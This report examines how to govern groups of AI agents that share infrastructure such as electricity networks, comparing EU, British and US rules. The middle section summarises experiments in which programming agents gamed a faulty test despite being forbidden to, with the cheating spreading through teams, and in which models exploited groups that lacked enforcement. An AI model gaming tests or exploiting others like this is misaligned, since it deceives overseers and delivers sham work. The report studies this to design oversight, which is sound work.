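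Another gap arises when many owners use the same software. A faulty update could make 10,000 chargers exceed their limits on the same night, yet count as only a first offence for each owner. The system should also count breaches against the company that supplied the software. As Reid and colleagues point out, dismissal and liability do not deter an agent, so a penalty has to reach a person or organisation that can change the agent's behaviour.

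The body imposing penalties also needs authority over every user of the shared resource. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) includes a game in which two groups draw on one pool and each can punish only its own members, so neither can punish overuse by the other. Companies that discipline only their own customers would have the same problem.

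Membership in a group that enforces rules cannot be optional either. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), language models chose between a group that punished free-riders and one that did not. According to the summary in *PAVE* (2026), models trained for reasoning systematically chose the group without enforcement and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the group with enforcement and cooperated. Borah adds that the reasoning models' choice lowered both their own payoffs and the group's.

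### A safe state when communication fails

Many of these controls stop working if a device loses its connection. For this problem, Reid and colleagues suggest little more than time limits that shut down abandoned agents, and tests that delay messages or make services unavailable, but power networks need more specific measures.

Suppose ten 7-kilowatt chargers share a cable that can carry 40 kilowatts for them. If they charge at full power whenever they lose their internet connection, they can overload the cable with 70 kilowatts. If they stop, the cable is safe, but an internet failure that affects 100,000 active chargers removes 700 megawatts of demand at once. A preset limit of 4 kilowatts each protects the cable without communication. The chargers should also move to that limit gradually and at slightly different times, and leave it the same way when the connection returns.

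The network operator has to choose the fallback limit, and the manufacturer has to build it into the charger. The limit must not be too generous. If it is 4 kilowatts and an owner normally receives 3 on a busy evening, the owner could get more power by unplugging the router.

### Human power to halt

Reid and colleagues argue that human reviewers need the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access or switch the system to manual operation. Stopping an agent must also stop any other agents it has started. People who handle constant requests for approval tend to approve them by reflex, so the framework recommends limiting each reviewer's workload and inserting known errors to see how many the reviewer catches.

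Even an attentive reviewer may be too slow for an event like the 2024 Virginia incident, which unfolded within seconds. Such events need automatic limits, with people deciding whether and when to turn the agents back on.

Each company can halt its own agents, but no single operator can stop a failure that spreads across several platforms. Reid and colleagues add that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for interrupting other companies' business. To stop chargers, an electricity network operator can cut power to a whole street, but that also turns off household appliances such as refrigerators. A more useful emergency command would make the chargers ignore their agents and follow a preset schedule.

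### Why testing one agent does not certify a group

An agent that requests 8 teraflops from an otherwise idle 20-teraflop server does no harm, so it would pass if tested alone, but five copies would overload the server. Agents may also behave differently once they see what others do.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with programming agents. Each task included one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade agents to cheat by writing code just to satisfy that test, and told them to report the problem if they could not complete the task. When working alone, 7 percent of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

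Rejecting the cheat offered limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the record still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After the warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record had no label, compared with 82 percent when it marked the cheat as accepted.

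Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. However, all the agents in these networks followed the rule on the next problem.

Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may simply show agents a method that works. Permission seems more relevant to shared resources, because an agent doesn't need an example to learn how to request more electricity. Separate evidence also supports the permission explanation. When agents working alone with no cheat to copy were told that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not told this.

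These were programming tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often energy agents would break a limit. But the results suggest that a system should refuse excessive requests immediately. If it grants them and fines the owner a month later, other agents may see only that the requests succeeded.

### What a group test should vary

Even a test of several agents can miss a failure if it covers only favourable conditions. Earlier experiments suggest that testers should vary four things.

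| What to vary | Settings to include | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Demand below, equal to and above supply | Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' agents preserved the reserve until demand exceeded its peak regrowth |
| Mix of models | One model, several models, and one agent that takes more | Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat in Vaid's tests, while most GPT-5.6 Luna agents did |
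| Shared information | Private readings, totals, and records of others' actions | Ezaki and colleagues' agents all chose the same server after seeing one success |
| Share of adopters | A few, half and nearly all users | Chong and colleagues' stronger agents lost their advantage as their numbers grew |

A shortage of resources can also change how well a control works, as it did for the laws that Rehm's agents wrote, so testers should try each control under scarcity. They should also be careful about ranking models. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, the reverse of the pattern in Vaid's experiments.

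Three settings for each of the four factors give 81 combinations. If a group fails in one run out of 100, there is about a 90 percent chance that the failure won't appear in ten runs. A 95 percent chance of seeing it takes about 300 runs per combination, or about 24,000 in total. That is feasible for simple agents in a simulator but expensive for language models. Testers could start with a few runs of each combination, then concentrate on those that come closest to failure.

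No company can test a mixed population of agents alone, because it cannot inspect or copy its competitors' agents. It can test its own agent against copies of itself, but those copies may share habits that a mixed population would not. Reid and colleagues therefore propose that the common rules require every participant to join tests in a shared environment.

Even a thorough joint test goes out of date. For example, a booking agent might pass when it competes with a handful of others, then face dozens of rivals with new strategies six months later. An approval should therefore specify the population tested, and operators should repeat the test when a major supplier updates its model or when adoption rises well beyond the tested range.

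### How much to control centrally

A central controller could avoid many of these problems by assigning every charging slot. However, an outage or a faulty command would then affect every user at once. The controller might also need data on when people leave home and what equipment they own, and its instructions would take time to arrive.

Delay is the easiest of these objections to answer, because local protective equipment can respond within a fraction of a second while a central system revises limits every few minutes. The fallback limit described above protects the cable during an outage but not from a mistaken command, so chargers should also refuse any instruction that exceeds a maximum stored in the device.

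Privacy is harder to protect. Reid and colleagues report that agents told to keep information private often reveal it while trying to be useful, for example by passing on when someone is available. A controller that only sets a power limit for each connection can avoid collecting most of this information. But if the controller also gives priority to urgent needs, it has to rely on what agents tell it.

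Cryptography can sometimes help by letting an agent prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. For example, an agent could prove that a buyer has enough money without disclosing the balance. A charger might prove in the same way that a car's battery is below 20 percent, but it could not prove that the owner plans to leave at six.

The evidence in earlier sections favours combining central and local control. In Mohammadi and colleagues' simulated district, a mix of the two gave the best balance. Central assignment could have added little in Ezaki and colleagues' server example, but it would help more on a street where every car needs several hours of charging.

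When a central party sets the limits and agents make their own choices within them, that party still has considerable power, as one party did in many of Borah's groups that collapsed. A network operator that also sold charging software could give its own customers the best slots without breaking any physical limit. An independent body should therefore set the limits, or at least be able to check how the operator divides capacity among competing companies' customers.

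## Legal oversight of agents in critical infrastructure

A network operator can limit what other companies' agents do only if a law or a contract gives it that power. The European Union regulates AI systems mainly according to their intended use. Great Britain plans to license companies that control household devices. The United States focuses on regulating the companies that run the high-voltage grid and its markets.

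To compare them, suppose a local network has room for 15 megawatts of car charging, and three companies each supply agents for 1,000 cars there, all with 7-kilowatt chargers. The first, an electricity retailer, sends charging schedules to its customers' cars. The second, a manufacturer, uses its own servers to pick the cheapest hours for its customers. The third, also a manufacturer, sells chargers that download prices and calculate their own schedules.

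At 1 a.m. the price drops close to zero and all 3,000 cars start charging. The network could carry the 14 megawatts that any two of the fleets would need, but all three need 21, so its protective equipment eventually cuts power to several thousand homes. Every agent worked as designed and followed the rules that applied to it.

### When infrastructure AI is high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI Act* (2026) describes two ways a system can qualify. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product. The second covers listed uses, including safety components in the management and operation of road traffic and of the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A system with a listed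 use is exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. For infrastructure, the preamble describes the term more narrowly, as a system that directly protects the infrastructure, people or property but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. A pressure monitor on a water main is an example, because water would still flow without it.

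In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines with examples from each sector.

| What the AI system does | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Analyses traffic flow but does not change the signals | No | It does not directly protect anyone, and traffic systems work without it |
| Senses pressure in the drinking-water supply | Yes | It is a safety component |
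| Predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance | No | Separate safety systems keep working |
| Patrols a heating plant as a robot | No | It can detect problems but not act on them |
| Forecasts electricity demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Warns a grid control room of a likely outage | No | An operator decides what to do, and the warning is one precaution among several |

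McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the result "a narrow gateway". For example, the Commission considers a system that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand, for instance every 15 minutes. It accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead market participants and affect grid stability, but does not class the system as high-risk, because the link between the system and the harm is not direct.

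The EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that people can monitor them, understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to trained people who have the authority to carry it out. The degree of oversight depends on the system's risk, autonomy and setting, so a person does not have to approve every decision.

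These duties do not apply yet. According to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for infrastructure AI to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now August 2028.

### An agent for one home

It is debatable whether the Act's high-risk rules cover an agent that schedules one home's appliances. Mondaq's *The EU AI Act* notes that the Act defines critical infrastructure broadly, which extends to the retail supply of electricity. The definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure endangers property. A manufacturer sells the same system to thousands of homes, so a faulty update could make devices in all of them start charging at the same time and damage a transformer, a danger that assessing each home separately would miss.

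On the other side, classification depends on a system's intended use, and a home agent's purpose is to save its owner money. Fuses and other protective equipment keep the network safe whether or not the agent works. The agent also affects the network less directly than the imbalance forecasts do, at least in that one home's demand is negligible. In the invented example, no agent failed, so the part of the definition about failure does not help.

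The case against high-risk status is stronger for an agent that only saves money than for software that a network operator relies on to keep a transformer within its limit, because that software has a protective purpose. Even then, the Commission might treat the software as one precaution among several if a fuse still protects the transformer.

The product route to high-risk classification could apply to some home devices. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* lists the EU's machinery and radio equipment laws among those this route covers, and a charger with a wireless connection is radio equipment. But scheduling charging for cheap hours is not a safety function. Software that prevented the charger from overheating would be a better candidate, if the law also required an outside body to assess the product.

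The Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so it does not cover a charger with a simple timer, even though three thousand such chargers set to start at 1 a.m. would cause the same overload.

### Britain's plan to license load controllers

Britain's approach is the same whether or not the software is AI. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026) sets out the government's decisions on licensing two kinds of business. A load controller creates the signals that control a household device's electricity use, or changes them to alter their effect. A flexibility service provider holds the contract with the household. The licence will apply to private electric cars, home chargers, electric heating and home batteries, and operating without a licence or an exemption will be an offence.

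A company is a load controller if it sends the device load control signals, such as an instruction to stop charging until midnight or a limit of 5 kilowatts between 5 and 7 p.m. A price is not a load control signal, because the device works out its own response.

In a notice issued alongside these decisions, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero proposed to exempt companies that control devices only for the household's benefit. A company would not qualify if it traded in the wholesale market or sold services to a network operator, or if it had a contract with such a company for the use of that load control. The exemption would therefore cover some but not all of the three companies in the example.

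| Company | Needs a licence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer that sends schedules | Yes | It trades in the wholesale market |
| Manufacturer that schedules on its own servers | No, if the exemption goes ahead | It acts only for the household |
| Manufacturer whose chargers schedule themselves | No | The chargers receive only a price |

Only a third of the demand in the overload would come from a licensed company. The UK government's draft *Electricity Act 1989 Load Control Licence Regulations 2026* exclude people who use the device themselves, so households would not need a licence. A general-purpose AI assistant that scheduled its user's car and sold nothing to the grid would probably be exempt too.

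The government's reason for the exemption is that the licence is for activities that help to run the electricity system. But a transformer's load depends on how much power the chargers draw, whatever their owners' or suppliers' purpose. The UK government had recognised this problem in December 2025, when it warned in its *Smart Secure Electricity Systems Programme* that changes in the half-hourly wholesale price could cause large automatic changes in demand.

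There are good arguments for a narrow licence. Some companies warned that manufacturers might remove smart features to avoid regulation. The government estimated that a smaller load controller would spend about £210,000 on cyber security in the first year and £132,000 a year afterwards, though it thought these figures were probably too high. For some small companies, the total cost of a licence could exceed 10 percent of revenue.

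The government is therefore also considering an exemption for small load controllers, with a threshold of 1, 5, 10 or 35 megawatts. It estimates that 1 megawatt is about 130 chargers. That many 7-kilowatt chargers could overload a 500-kilowatt transformer by themselves if they were all connected to it. The government acknowledges that devices clustered in one area pose a greater risk, but says a location-based rule would be too complex for the first phase.

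### What a British licence would require

A licensed load controller will have to consider how its instructions could affect devices and the electricity system, and use data from trusted sources. Several companies objected that they cannot see network conditions or control what others do. The government replied that this requirement, called the "load control check", covers only foreseeable risks and reasonable steps to reduce them. In the example, the retailer's cars need 7 of the 15 megawatts available, so the retailer could reasonably conclude that its schedule was safe.

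Load controllers will also have to join the industry codes that govern Britain's electricity networks. The government has left the bodies that run those codes to decide what load controllers must do. The codes could include a duty to share a local network's capacity, but nobody has written one yet. New rules for the devices themselves would apply more widely. The government plans to require heating appliances to have smart functions, and to set minimum technical standards for smart home batteries and chargers, from 31 December 2027.

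The cyber security duties are much more detailed. A licensee that controls less than 300 megawatts will have to submit an annual cyber security assessment and report significant incidents within 72 hours. Companies that control 300 megawatts or more will come under the same security law as other operators of essential services. According to the UK government's *Large load controllers*, they must notify their regulator within three months of reaching that threshold. The threshold is based on the devices' maximum rated power, so about 43,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts would reach it, even if they never all ran at once.

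The larger companies' duties depend on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the House of Commons considered the House of Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November 2026. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a government amendment from October intended to help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen.

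The government intended to put the licensing regulations before Parliament in autumn 2026. The energy regulator, Ofgem, would accept applications from March 2027, and the licence would become compulsory in March 2028. Until then, none of the three companies in the example would need one. Smaller licensees would have until September 2029 to show that they meet the cyber standards.

### Which US rules are binding

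In 2005 the US Congress gave FERC authority over mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. NERC writes and enforces these standards. The law excludes local distribution, which is regulated mainly by the states. The overload in the example would therefore fall outside NERC's standards unless it spread to the high-voltage grid.

Federal rules apply to some groups of home devices through the wholesale electricity markets. In 2020, FERC's Order 2222 required regional market operators to let companies combine small devices into groups as small as 100 kilowatts and sell the devices' services. The order also requires procedures that let a local utility override the market operator's instructions when the utility's network is at risk. These procedures do not apply to chargers that only respond to a retail price, because those chargers take no part in the wholesale market.

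| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| NERC's operating standards | In force | Bind the companies that run the high-voltage grid |
| FERC's Order 2222 | Market operators are putting it into practice in stages | Binds regional market operators |
| NERC's May 2026 alert on large computing sites | Issued | Grid companies must report their response, but an alert is not a reliability standard |
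| NERC's proposed standards for large computing sites | Passed their final ballot by mid-October | Not binding until FERC approves them |
| PJM's proposed requirements for the same kind of site | Submitted to FERC in November | Would bind sites in PJM's area if FERC approves them |
| Federal guidance on AI in industrial control systems | Published in December 2025 | Voluntary |

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies in several countries advise infrastructure operators to keep people responsible for decisions about safety and to plan for AI failures. NERC's operating standards, by contrast, are mandatory whatever software a control room uses. They require certified operators and an assessment of the network's condition at least every 30 minutes.

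The proposed standards for large loads would not cover groups of home devices, because each device connects separately at low voltage. Ten thousand home chargers can together draw 70 megawatts, more than the 50-megawatt threshold for computing sites.

### Noticing and stopping the overload

In all three jurisdictions, the local network operator is responsible for noticing the overload, because only it can measure total demand. It may not notice in time, since many local networks have few sensors. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Energy Independence Bill* (2026) factsheets include one on an "asset visibility installer obligation", which could help network operators if it gives them the chargers' locations.

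The companies have weaker duties to notice. If the EU did class their agents as high-risk, they would have to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. But the Act counts a disruption of infrastructure as serious only if it is irreversible, so a power cut of a few hours would probably qualify only if it seriously harmed people or property. Britain's 72-hour rule would not apply because it covers cyber security incidents, and the chargers were not attacked.

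Germany has a more precise remedy than cutting power to a whole area. Since 2024, its network operators have been able to limit newly installed chargers and heat pumps to 4.2 kilowatts each when a local overload threatens, and owners get lower network charges in return. If this rule covered every charger in the example, demand would fall from 21 to 12.6 megawatts and nobody would lose power. The rule works for all three companies, whether timers or AI agents control the chargers.

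Britain's industry codes could give network operators a similar power over licensed load controllers, but two of the three companies in the example would not need a licence. In the US, the override in Order 2222 would help only if the retailer's cars were taking part in the wholesale market that night. Otherwise, the utility would depend on state rules and on its contracts with customers.

### Who is liable for a combined effect

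The AI Act does not provide compensation for damage. Britain's licence will give customers of a flexibility service provider access to an ombudsman, but someone who loses a freezer full of food in a power cut might not be a customer, and would then have to rely on general liability law.

In a negligence case, a court usually asks whether the damage would have happened without the defendant's conduct. In the example it would not have, because the network could have carried any two of the fleets. Each company is therefore a necessary cause. But suppose a fourth company also had 1,000 cars charging, bringing demand to 28 megawatts. If any one company had not charged its cars, demand would still have been 21 megawatts, so each could argue that it made no difference. Courts in different countries deal with this problem in different ways.

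It would be harder to prove that any company was careless. All three followed the rules, and none knew how much power the others' cars would draw. Following the rules does not rule out negligence, but it helps a defendant. If the network operator tells all three companies what happened, a second overload becomes foreseeable, and carelessness would be easier to prove. Britain's load control check would then also become more demanding for the retailer. Requiring network operators to report overloads to the companies involved would therefore help prevent later cases and make any that occur easier to decide.

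The EU's new Product Liability Directive removes the need to prove carelessness. It treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The neighbour would still have to show that a product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A charger designed without allowing for thousands of others starting at once might be defective, but its manufacturer could answer that preventing local overloads is the network operator's job. If several companies were liable for the same damage, the neighbour could claim the full amount from any of them.

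British product liability law dates from 1987, and it is unclear whether it covers software supplied without a physical product. This matters most for the retailer, which sells no chargers. In the US, state law would decide the case, and utilities' terms of service often limit what they owe for power cuts.

Suing the car owners would be pointless, since each contributed one three-thousandth of the demand. After a first overload, the neighbour will most likely bear the loss, apart from any fixed payment the network operator owes for a long power cut. If the operator then installs a larger transformer, all its customers, including those without a car, will pay for it through their bills.

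### Whether people can supervise agents this fast

If each of the 3,000 agents reviewed its schedule every half hour, they would make 144,000 decisions a day. A person who spent five seconds checking each one would need 200 hours. Human supervisors therefore have to set limits in advance, watch total demand and intervene when it gets too high.

In the example, an operator would have time to intervene. If random delays spread the chargers' start times evenly over ten minutes, as Britain's rules for chargers can do, demand would reach 15 megawatts after about seven minutes. Transformers can also tolerate a moderate overload for a while. An operator who could monitor demand live and reduce charging could prevent the power cut. On the high-voltage grid, operators may not have time to intervene, as the 2024 Virginia event showed.

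Operators may not act even when they have enough time. Before the North American blackout of August 2003, the alarm software in an Ohio control room failed without warning. Power lines went out of service over the next two hours, and for more than an hour the operators did not realise that their alarms had stopped working. The blackout affected about 50 million people. The software was not AI, but the case shows how much operators depend on their tools to alert them to problems.

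Research on other kinds of automation supports this. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that people busy with other tasks tend to monitor automated systems poorly. This was true of experts as well as beginners, and practice did not prevent it. People also missed problems that an imperfect decision aid failed to point out, even with training or instructions. The AI Act requires companies to help supervisors stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI, but these findings suggest that awareness alone will not prevent over-reliance.

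The Commission's example of a system that warns a control room of likely outages is also open to doubt. The Commission reasons that a false warning would not cause an outage. But a missed warning could be more dangerous, as it was in Ohio, particularly if operators have come to expect the system to alert them. The Commission also argues that the warning is only one precaution among several, but this holds only if operators keep using the others. Because such a system is not high-risk, the Act's duties on human oversight would not apply to it. Control rooms could still run regular drills in which the system stays silent during a simulated overload, to test whether operators notice the overload on their own.
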